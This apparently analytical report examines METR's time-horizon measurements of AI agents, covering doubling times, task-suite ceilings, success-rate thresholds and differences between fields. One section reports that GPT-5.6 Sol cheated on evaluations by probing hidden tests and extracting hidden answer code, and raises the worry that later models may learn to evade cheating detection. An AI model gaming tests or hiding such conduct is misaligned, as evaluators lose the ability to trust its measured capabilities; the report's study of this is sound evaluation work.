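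WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent training. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect. The three measures that showed acceleration cover mainly programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. They are good evidence that METR's tasks did not create the acceleration, but weak evidence that progress also sped up on other kinds of work.

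If there was a one-off jump, the 89-day doubling time would also overstate later growth, because a single line fitted to all models since 2024 includes the jump in its slope. Among reasoning models alone, the horizon doubled about every three and a half months, from 19 minutes for o1-preview to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. That is slower than doubling every 89 days, but still twice as fast as the original seven-month trend.

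### From 12 hours to a working month

Extending the trend turns small differences in doubling time into large differences in forecast dates. Kwa and colleagues count a month of work as 167 working hours, so going from a 12-hour horizon to a one-month horizon takes 3.8 doublings. At 89 days per doubling, the horizon reaches one month in about 11 months, in January 2027, while at 207 days per doubling it takes about 26 months, until April 2028.

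The uncertainty in Claude Opus 4.6's horizon matters about as much. The table gives the time from February 2026 to a horizon of 167 hours, using the estimate and both ends of its confidence interval.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 15 months | 22 months | 34 months |
| 12 hours | 11 months | 16 months | 26 months |
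| 66 hours | 4 months | 6 months | 9 months |

Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was that horizons would reach one month in mid-2029. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon was already about two doublings above their trend line, so growth at the same rate from there would reach one month more than a year earlier.

All these dates assume a constant doubling time. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that it would return to seven months in 2026 or 2027. Even if it does, two years of doubling every three and a half months would leave horizons about ten times as long as the old trend would have produced.

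## What happened when models outgrew the test tasks?

By the spring of 2026 the best agents were completing most of METR's test tasks, and too few failures remained to determine their 50% horizons. In June, cheating by one model made the problem worse. In November METR reported on longer tasks, called TH2, which extend the scale but rely mostly on estimates of how long people would need to complete them. Horizons have clearly kept growing fast, but nobody knows the best agent's current horizon to within a factor of two.

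### Why a horizon needs failures

The 50% horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve crosses 50%, so the data have to include tasks both shorter and longer than that. Lee describes this as bracketing a model's ability between easy tasks it can solve and harder ones it can't. If an agent passes every task, the fit gives no finite horizon, because a longer horizon always makes the observed successes a little more probable.

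When an agent fails only a few tasks, its estimated time horizon is finite but fragile. Suppose a test has 20 one-hour tasks, 20 four-hour tasks and none longer, and an agent passes 18 of the one-hour tasks. Its estimated horizon then depends on how many of the four-hour tasks it passes.

| Four-hour tasks passed | Fitted 50% horizon | Predicted success on 40-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 16 hours | 33% |
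| 16 of 20 | 43 hours | 51% |
| 17 of 20 | about 720 hours | 72% |

Two more successes turn a horizon of two working days into one of more than four working months. Each success raises the curve but also flattens it, so each multiplies the horizon by a larger factor than the last. The upper limit of such a horizon therefore tends to be much further from the estimate than the lower limit. Adding 20 tasks of 40 hours each would make the estimate much more precise, because an agent that passes a third of them is easy to distinguish from one that passes nearly three quarters.

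METR's confidence intervals reflect this fragility because METR calculates them from randomly redrawn versions of the test set. Suppose an agent's failures on long tasks all come from three task families. About one redraw in 20 will leave out all three, and the curve fitted to the remaining tasks can then cross 50% success at an enormous task length. These redraws can determine the upper limit of a 95% interval, since only 2.5% of redraws lie above it.

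When few tasks are close in length to a model's time horizon, their subject matter also starts to affect the result. *How to game the METR plot* describes an early case in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all six of the original suite's two-to-four-hour tasks, most of which were cybersecurity contests. The post suggests that Anthropic may have been wary of training the model for such work because attackers could use the same skills.

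### Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from five to 66 hours. That interval spans more than three and a half doublings, about as much as the horizon grew in the year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6. In a post that Lee quotes, David Rein of METR warned readers to take the label "extremely noisy" literally.

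In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says the estimate is noisy because METR's suite has far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones, and because the lengths of the long tasks are more often guesses. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally, but she still used it to judge her January 2026 forecast that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, that forecast already seemed much too conservative to her.

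When METR (2026) released TH1.1 in January, it noted that the new suite still had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't complete, and made harder tests a priority. On 8 May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. It also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 take people that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

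An estimate of "at least 16 hours" still rules out the idea that Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour result was a fluke that later models would fail to match. But it cannot show how much better the newer model is, and fitting a trend line requires a specific value for each model.

The chart also became less complete. METR's policy is to publish a model's horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind. In August 2026 METR still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without a horizon, and its log of updates ended with Claude Mythos Preview. METR has limited staff, and one measurement usually takes at least a week or two because the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repairs and people have to check suspicious runs. The gaps therefore don't prove that the models were too good to measure.

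Reporting the 80% horizon postpones the ceiling problem, because that horizon is shorter and falls where the suite has more tasks. Naam gives a value of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The 80% horizon is growing too, so it will eventually reach the same ceiling.

Like METR's suite, the tasks in a separate project called *Think Fast* have a ceiling. The project measures horizons for models that have to answer without first writing out a chain of reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly saturated these tasks, and could place its 50% horizon only between eight minutes and an hour, most likely at 15 to 40 minutes. The project's median forecast had been that such horizons could exceed seven minutes by 2028. Even the bottom of the range is above that, so the test still showed that progress was faster than forecast.

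### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was hard to measure also because it cheated in some runs. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) gives three horizons for the model on TH1.1, depending on how METR scores those runs.

| Runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
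| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting faults in the test environment, or by using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests in one case, and extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer in another. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold.

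The scoring matters this much because the cheating affected some of the long tasks, where METR has little data. The highest of the three values, 270 hours, is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, 11.3 hours. That difference is bigger than the growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares 270 hours to nearly seven full working weeks. A value of 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview.

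All three ways of scoring have a defect:

- Counting cheating as failure gives the agent no credit for tasks that it could have solved honestly but found easier to cheat on. The resulting horizon is probably too short.
- Counting it as success breaks the link between task length and difficulty. Copying the answer to a 30-hour task may be no harder than copying the answer to a one-hour task.
- Leaving out the runs seems neutral, but if an agent cheats mostly when it is stuck, the remaining runs make it look better than it is. It also left METR with no data at all on several informative long tasks, which explains an upper limit equal to more than five years of full-time work.

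Counting cheating as failure is the most sensible of these methods for measuring what an agent can do within the rules, and METR applies it to every model. But METR does not consider any of the three horizons a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol. It also suspects that the scaffold's prompts and a task's exact wording affect how often a model cheats. If so, two testers could get different horizons for the same model because one stated the rules more clearly.

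The result also depends on how much of the cheating METR catches. According to METR, language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several people then review the flagged runs and decide the scores. Any cheating they miss counts as a success. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated fairly openly, and METR worries that later models may seem better behaved only because they have learned to avoid detection. Their measured horizons would then be too long, and no one could tell from the data.

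METR instead judged the model's capabilities from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research, and could not fully automate AI research. This is a reasonable way to assess a model's risk, but it can't test whether the trend still holds, because it assumes that it does. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it did not change any conclusions because of their review.

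### The longer tasks of November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next capability update on 20 November 2026. TH2 includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in TH1.1, and some are more open-ended. METR has formal baselines for only a few of them.

The cost of timing people helps explain this. At the pay and success rates of the earlier HCAST tasks, timing three successful completions of a single 200-hour task would take about six attempts and 1,200 hours of work, and would cost $60,000 to $120,000 before bonuses. Those 1,200 hours are nearly half the human hours behind the entire 2025 paper. The real cost would probably be higher, since people fail long tasks more often.

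The update puts the doubling time at 3.6 months, with an interval from 2.1 to 4.9 months. The original paper's doubling time was almost seven months, but *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives roughly four months for the original chart, which could make the change look like a slight acceleration. The new estimate lies between METR's January 2026 figures for models since 2024 and for models since 2023. Its interval excludes the old seven-month rate but is too wide to show whether growth sped up or slowed down during 2026.

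Kinniment and colleagues also give a naive extrapolation, which simply extends the line. It has the 50% horizon reaching 200 hours, or five full working weeks, in July 2027. Kwa and colleagues had not expected even a one-month horizon until mid-2029.

Counting back from July 2027 at 3.6 months per doubling gives a horizon of about 40 hours in early November 2026. This fits Faisal's account, based on reporting by The Information, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reached a similar value of 30 to 40 hours by converting Anthropic's internal index of its models' capabilities into task lengths. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but it can't confirm METR's estimates of how long the new tasks take. Such conversions use the past relation between capability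 scores and METR's horizons, so any errors in METR's scale carry over to the results.

The July 2027 date could be off by several months. Starting from 40 hours in early November 2026, a doubling time of 2.1 months would put the 200-hour horizon in April 2027, and one of 4.9 months would put it in October. An error in the starting horizon matters about as much. If the true figure is 2.3 times longer or shorter than 40 hours, the date moves by a little over four months, even with the doubling time fixed at 3.6 months.

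### Tasks that need judgement

Longer tasks let the test measure more capable models, but only on work that a program can score. For the November update, METR also tested judgement that matters for automating AI research, where success is harder to define. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

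The evaluation designs have still improved. METR grades those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year ago the designs were "clearly below the bar". Press accounts describe this result differently, and according to Faisal's article, no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. METR's staff would not have used any of the designs, so it's safer to treat "borderline above" as progress than as a pass.

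These grades can't extend the horizon trend. Going from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year is an improvement, but nobody knows how many doublings it represents or whether the next step up the scale is larger or smaller. The grades also depend on the graders' taste. Human completion time would supply a unit, but METR would still need an agreed standard for when a design or a rating of an argument counts as a success.

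Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests and was not surprised that the models fell short. The results weaken the case that a model with a 40-hour horizon on checkable tasks can do a week of research in general, because researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running.

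### The trend and the level

METR can still measure the trend in time horizons better than it can measure any single model's horizon. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the trend changed much less than the individual horizons did, because an error that affects every model equally leaves the trend's slope unchanged.

TH2 weakens that protection. Older agents fail almost all of the new tasks, so their horizons barely depend on METR's estimates of the tasks' lengths. But the newest agents' horizons depend heavily on those estimates, so an error in them would raise or lower only the recent end of the trend line, changing its slope.

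Suppose METR has overestimated the length of the long tasks by a factor of two, so that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has a horizon of 20 hours instead of 40. The doubling time since GPT-4o, which had a horizon of five minutes in May 2024, would rise only from 3.1 months to 3.5. The doubling time since Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, would rise from four months to more than nine. Growth since 2024 is therefore fast even if the new estimates are this far off, but the rate of growth within 2026 depends heavily on their accuracy.

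Data from real work could help, because real work has no such ceiling. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents inside the company succeeded at 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October, which leaves plenty of failures to measure. The most useful addition to METR's own scale would be human completion times for a few dozen tasks of 40 hours or more. At HCAST pay rates, and if half of all attempts succeed, timing three successful completions of each of 24 such tasks would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 before bonuses.

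## How much does the required success rate change the answer?

In METR's measurements, requiring an agent to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50% shortens its horizon by a factor of about 4 to 11. Requiring 99% would shorten it by a factor of 70 to more than 1,000. The second range is wide because nobody has enough data at high success rates, so the estimate depends on which curve one extrapolates.

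### From the slope to the 80% horizon

METR reads both horizons off the same logistic curve, so the 80% horizon depends entirely on the 50% horizon h and the slope β. Solving the curve's formula for task length gives the horizon at any success rate p:

t = h × 2^(−ln(p/(1 − p))/β)

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of success. At 80% the odds are 4, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 1.39/β doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore half as long as the 50% horizon if the slope β is a steep 1.39, but 3.4 doublings shorter, or less than a tenth as long, if β is a flat 0.41.

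| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (original suite) | 59 min | 15 min | 4 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (original suite) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 11 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (TH1.1) | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 10 | 0.41 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (TH1.1) | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at least 5 | at most 0.59 |

Naam's figure of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon would make its ratio at least four.

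Claude Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% horizon, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* notes that its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. The model may still have improved on short tasks. In his January note for METR, Kwa warns that the curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately. Getting better at very long tasks can therefore flatten a model's curve and lower its 80% horizon, even if the model does no worse on any task.

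Stray failures on easy tasks flatten the curve and shorten the 80% horizon. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon would almost double, to over two hours, if its failures on tasks under 15 minutes were excluded. Errors in the recorded human completion times have a similar effect. If a task takes two hours but METR has recorded it as 20 minutes, a failure on it counts as a failure on an easy task.

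METR's rough correction for those errors changes Claude Opus 4.6's pair of horizons to 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes. The ratio between them is then six, close to the four to six that Kwa and colleagues found for earlier models, so much of the tenfold gap may come from the measurement. METR also predicted results on unseen task families better when it gave every model the same slope than when it gave each its own. Models with the same slope have the same ratio, so there is little evidence that Claude Opus 4.5 was really less consistent than its predecessors.

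### A half-life for AI agents

A logistic curve describes how success falls with task length but does not explain it. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation. Suppose a task is a chain of steps, an agent has to get through all of them, and it has the same small chance of failing in each minute of human time. Success then declines with task length in the way that a radioactive substance decays:

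p = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

An agent's 50% horizon, T₅₀, is also its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The model has no slope to estimate, so the 50% horizon determines all the others. The 80% horizon is log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or about a third of it. The 90% horizon is about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth, and each additional nine in the success rate (99.9%, 99.99%) divides the horizon by about ten. If the 50% horizon is 16 hours, the 80% horizon is a little over five hours and the 99% horizon is 14 minutes.

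Claude Mythos Preview's measured 80% horizon of three to four hours is shorter than predicted, even though 16 hours is only the lower limit of its 50% horizon. The prediction was closer for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 19 minutes compared with the 15 METR measured, and much less accurate for Claude Opus 4.5, at an hour and a half compared with 27 minutes.

Ord drew his curve over METR's results for six agents and judged, without a formal comparison, that it fitted about as well as the logistic curve overall, better for some agents and worse for others. His main argument for it was simplicity, since it needs one number per agent and METR's needs two. He also noticed that his curve did not fit the human results. METR's baseliners succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate implies about 6% success at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%.

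### Does the failure rate fall as a task goes on?

Gus Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption of a constant failure rate on METR's data. He fitted a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical researchers use for risks that change over time. Written in terms of the half-life, it is

p = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's model. When k is above 1, the risk of failure rises as a task goes on, as it does for a machine that wears out. When k is below 1, the risk falls, so an agent that has survived the early steps is less likely to fail at the later ones.

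Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, with the leading ones between 0.6 and 0.9. More capable models failed less at every stage, but their k was no lower. The human baseliners had a k of about 0.37. If a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would therefore do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

This persuaded Ord, who withdrew his hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). A curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, but he thought it significant that the estimates of k for every model were on the same side of 1. Claude Opus 4.5 still puzzled him. Because it had a long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon, he had expected its k to be low, like that of people. Hamilton's estimate was instead similar to those for other agents, and Ord suspected that noise was the reason.

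Hamilton's Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve each fitted better for seven models, and the overall comparison slightly favoured the logistic. Ord still leans towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible a priori. The two curves are almost identical in the middle, where most of the data lies, but differ at the ends. The table applies all three curves to an agent with a 50% horizon of exactly 16 hours, with the logistic slope chosen to match an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

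| | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | Logistic curve (β = 0.59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 5 h 9 min | 2 h 25 min | 3 h 6 min |
| 90% horizon | 2 h 26 min | 42 min | 1 h 11 min |
| 99% horizon | 14 min | 50 seconds | 4 min |
| Success on a 64-hour task | 6% | 20% | 24% |

The Weibull and logistic curves give 80% horizons that differ by a factor of about two and 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 17. The gap can be larger elsewhere: Ord puts the Weibull's 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic one, and Hamilton reports gaps of 10 to 100 times at the highest success rates.

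### Half of the tasks, or half of the time?

METR's data record whether each run passed, so these curves compare short tasks with different, longer ones. A falling failure rate could therefore come from differences between tasks, and none of the curves shows that an agent becomes more reliable as a run goes on.

In METR's tests, GPT-5 passed about a third of the tasks near its horizon on every run and failed another third on every run, which suggests that those differences are large. If a single half-life applied to every task, GPT-5 would have had a 40 to 63% chance of passing each of these tasks. Six runs of the same task would all have had the same result at most 7% of the time, rather than about two thirds of the time.

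So tasks of equal length are not equally hard for an agent, and a 50% success rate mostly reflects which tasks it can do. Ord's explanation could still hold for each task separately. In a footnote to his first paper, he notes that averaging over tasks with different constant failure rates produces a success curve that falls more slowly at long lengths, as if the failure rate were declining.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on half of all tasks and 64 hours on the other half. Its 50% horizon over the whole set is about 12 hours. A single half-life of 12 hours would give an 80% horizon of 3 hours 52 minutes, but the mixture gives 2 hours 40 minutes, because the harder tasks cause failures even when they are short. Hamilton's fit would show a k below 1 for this agent, even though its failure rate is constant within each task. The human curve combines people of different ability,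 so its low k may have a similar explanation. It is therefore weak evidence that people are better than agents at recovering from mistakes.

A second attempt also helps more when failures come from chance than when they come from the task. If an agent had an even chance at every task, five attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time. GPT-5 fails about a third of the tasks every time, so retrying could not raise the share it solves above about two thirds. But an employer who could tell in advance which third GPT-5 completes reliably could delegate those tasks with little risk, even though they are as long as the ones it never completes.

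### Why nobody measures a 99% horizon

Many jobs need a success rate far above 80%. Epoch AI suggested in 2025 that real tasks often require 95% or more, and extended METR's logistic curve to 99%. When the best 50% horizon was an hour, the extrapolated 99% horizon was under a minute. Epoch AI called this a naive extrapolation, and Kwa and colleagues were not confident that they could measure even a 95% horizon.

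Kwa estimates in a note for METR that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, while TH1.1 has 228 tasks across all lengths. Passing all 300 would be just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that an agent fails no more than 1% of the time. The tasks have to be diverse because a narrow set could leave out the kind of problem the agent fails on in actual use. For current models, they would also have to be very short, which METR says makes them harder to design and time.

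Faulty tasks are another obstacle. If 2% of the tasks had broken scoring or unfair instructions, a perfect agent would score 98% at every length, and its 99% horizon would be zero. Many tests of AI ability have a higher error rate than that, and METR had to remove or revise 68 tasks for TH1.1.

Telling the rival curves apart would take even more data. Hamilton thinks that detecting a difference where failures are as rare as one in 10,000 could take more than 10,000 to 20,000 largely independent easy tasks. Even the 80% horizon is uncertain, since *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* puts it at about a tenth of METR's estimate.

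### Do the 50% and 80% horizons grow together?

Over the long run, the 80% and 50% horizons have grown at nearly the same rate. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 204 days for the 80% horizon and 207 for the 50% horizon. Any of the three curves would produce this if its shape stayed the same as models improved, because every horizon would then grow by the same factor. For this reason, METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, though it can't check this.

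The 80% horizon grew more slowly than the 50% horizon between o3 and Claude Opus 4.6, but it may since have caught up. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon doubled about three and a half to four times, and the 50% horizon doubled at least four times. The two could still be diverging, since nobody knows how far above 16 hours the latest 50% horizon is.

If the trends stay parallel, requiring a higher success rate delays when an agent reaches a given task length but does not change the growth rate. Ord calculated that, with a doubling time of seven months, the delay in his model is about one year for 80% and four years for 99%. At METR's November 2026 doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay for 99% would be 22 months. Hamilton's curve with a k of 0.6 would make it a little over three years at that same doubling time.

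### Choosing a success rate

The 50% horizon is best for comparing models and following the trend because it is the easiest to estimate. It also suits work whose errors are easy to detect. If a company already has an automatic test for its software, an agent that repairs the software half the time is useful, since the test rejects bad repairs before they do harm.

An 80% horizon is a better guide when a person has to check every result, because each failure takes up that person's time. Kwa's minimum of 98% is for work that is both critical and hard to check. Summarizing a patient's medical history is an example, because the doctor who relies on the summary may never notice that it omits an allergy. No published horizon covers such work. The measured success rates may also overstate how well agents would do at it, because very few of the test tasks penalize a single mistake, according to Kwa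 and colleagues. An agent that deletes a file and then restores it still passes, but in real work the deletion might be permanent.

An employer choosing between an agent and a person also needs to know how often the person fails. Epoch AI notes that METR's baseliners succeeded on nearly all four-second tasks but only about half of the one-hour tasks. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum post, argues that holding agents to one success rate at every length therefore understates their progress towards human level. The argument is sound in principle, but many of the baseliners gave up early, so their success rate is a low standard for comparison. An employee with a week to finish a project would probably succeed more often.

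## How much do horizons differ between kinds of task?

An AI agent's 50% horizon can be up to 100 times longer for one kind of task than for another. In 2025 METR found horizons of roughly one to three hours for programming, mathematics and science questions, but only a minute or two for operating a computer, although horizons in both groups were growing at similar rates. Newer data from outside software is scarce, but it suggests that horizons for computer use are still much shorter, and that in much written office work a task's length hardly predicts whether AI will succeed.

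### METR's comparison of fields

The main comparison, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, dates from July 2025, so its horizons are long out of date. METR took published scores on nine benchmarks and drivers' reports on Tesla's self-driving software, ran almost no new tests, and estimated how long the tasks would take people.

| Data | Kind of task | Where the human times came from |
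|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repairs | Annotators' estimates |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contests | Thomas Kwa's memory of practising similar problems (8, 20 or 40 minutes) |
| MATH | Mathematics contests | Kwa's own attempts at 28 questions |
| Mock AIME | Harder mathematics contests | The exam's three hours, divided among 15 questions |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | Two experts' time annotations per question |
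| OSWorld | Desktop programs | Length of human demonstrations |
| WebArena | Websites | Records of people doing the tasks |
| RLBench | Robot manipulation | Length of demonstrations |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video |
| Tesla | Driving | Distance driven, at an assumed speed |

When a benchmark reported results separately for easy and hard tasks, METR could fit both the horizon and the slope of the success curve. For benchmarks that reported only an overall score, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and found the horizon that would produce that score. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut usually came within 25% of the full calculation. It is less accurate when the true slope is far from 0.6. LiveCodeBench's slope is steeper, so the shortcut overestimated the best models' horizons there.

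Horizons on science questions, mathematics and programming were 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Horizons on the computer-use benchmarks OSWorld and WebArena were 40 to 100 times shorter, with similar doubling times. For driving, METR counted an hour without the driver taking over as success at a one-hour task. The driving horizon doubled only about every 20 months.

METR could not calculate a meaningful horizon for video. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. But video length is a poor substitute for human time, because a question about a long video may need no more steps than one about a short video, and a person can skip through the video to find the answer. Pay was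 also a poor substitute. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant relation to a job's price.

### Why growth can look alike when levels differ

If two fields improve equally fast but one is behind, the ratio between their horizons stays the same. METR put computer use about two years behind mathematics and programming. If horizons double every four months, they double six times in two years, so a field two years behind has a horizon 64 times shorter. A large difference in horizons can therefore reflect a fairly short delay.

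Similar growth is not surprising if most of these fields use the same general-purpose models, since a better model tends to be better at many things. The length of the horizon depends more on the field. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) lists plentiful data among four conditions that favour software. OpenAI, for example, trained its Codex model on code from 54 million public repositories. Computer use was held back by a simpler problem, inaccurate mouse clicks, which OSWorld's creators found in more than 75% of the 550 failures they examined, often after the agent had planned the right steps. METR doubted that clicking could explain the poor results on WebArena, where agents could read the page's underlying structure.

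A reader of Transformer cited METR's comparison as evidence against critics who had expected the trend to stop at software. In a reply on Transformer's site, Witkin argued that the ten trends can't confirm one another because the other benchmarks share the faults of METR's own: many of the human times are guesses, the tasks are unrealistic, and AI companies train aggressively for all of them.

Witkin is right about the guesses, as the table shows, but a uniform error in them would not change the growth rates. Training for the tests is a more serious problem because it could speed up progress on benchmarks but not on other work. METR warns that benchmark tasks are cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on, and that people may build benchmarks in fields where they expect quick progress. Driving was the only real-world activity in the comparison, and it improved most slowly.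 That fits Witkin's objection, but the driving data cover only Tesla, and METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead.

### Newer results from outside software

Few researchers have repeated METR's exercise, partly because they lack data on how long the tasks take people. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks for agents, found that most of the well-known agent benchmarks it checked give no clear figures for this.

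The 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim using receipts, bank records and an old report, while new emails change what it should do. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks, but 83.5% of those in a revised version of the original benchmark.

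If we assume that every task has the median length and that the slope is 0.6, METR's shortcut gives a rough horizon of 13 minutes on the old benchmark and 20 minutes on the new one. These estimates are quite close for two such different tests. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours on METR's tasks, 36 to 55 times as long, so computer use was probably still about as far behind in mid-2026 as a year earlier.

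Agents now fail for different reasons, though. Those in *OSWorld 2.0* could operate the programs, but they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, or guessed when they should have asked the user.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of ordinary work, found very different results. It used more than 6,000 tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations, limited to those where a language model might save at least 10% of the time. Forty-one models wrote answers, and people with experience of the job judged whether a manager would accept each answer without edits. In mid-2024 the best models succeeded at about 60% of tasks that take people an hour and a half, and by the third quarter of 2025 at 70%.

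Longer tasks were only slightly harder. The natural logarithm of the odds of success fell by 0.27 for each tenfold increase in task length, compared with 1.08 when Mertens and colleagues analysed METR's data in the same way. Because the curve is so flat, the horizon depends almost entirely on the success rate chosen. The 80% horizon never exceeded about five minutes, but the slope of 0.27 and the 60% success rate imply a 50% horizon of about 48 hours for mid-2024. GPT-4o, released that spring, had a horizon of about nine minutes on METR's original tasks. By late 2025 the implied horizon would be about 2,000 hours, a full working year. That figure is not credible, because most of the tasks took people between one and ten hours.

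The doubling time has the same weakness. Mertens and colleagues calculate 2.7 months, which is shorter than most estimates from METR's data. When the curve is flat, a small gain in success produces a large gain in task length. If their curve were as steep as the one from METR's tasks, the same improvement would give a doubling time of about 11 months. They prefer to report how long the failure rate takes to halve, which is 2.2 to 2.8 years.

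The form of the test probably explains more of the difference than the subject matter does, since computing and mathematical jobs in the same survey had a slope of 0.29, almost as flat as the average. The models received everything they needed in the prompt and answered in at most 700 words, so a "long" task did not require many steps that depended on earlier ones. Mertens and colleagues also point out that their tasks, unlike METR's, often have no fixed right answer. Errors in the workers' reported times could also flatten the curve, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference.

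Among tasks with a substantial written part, success rates ranged from 50% for legal work to 69% for installation, maintenance and repair. For about half of the job families, including law, the data showed no clear relation between task length and success. A time horizon for legal work would be meaningless, because a one-percentage-point change in the success rate could move it from zero to infinity.

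### How much does mess matter?

Even within software, tasks of the same length differ in how messy they are. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features they expected to make real work harder than a test. These include a resource that can run out, an opponent who exploits mistakes, surroundings that change by themselves, and having no way to check an answer before submitting it. Two contractors and a researcher marked which features each HCAST and RE-Bench task had, giving it a messiness score from 0 to 16. The average was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

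For each point of messiness, agents' success rate was about 8 percentage points lower than task length predicted. At a slope of 0.6, a fall in success rate from 50% to 42% corresponds to a horizon about 30% shorter. The tidiest kind of research paper is about six points messier than the average test task, which would make the horizon roughly one-ninth as long if the pattern continues well beyond the data.

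On tasks of less than an hour, progress was no slower in the messier group than in the tidier one, with success rates in both rising by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. If progress on research papers were also no slower, a horizon nine times shorter would mean a lag of about a year at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. But even the "messy" group was fairly tidy, so progress could still be slower on work with a messiness score of 12 or 15.

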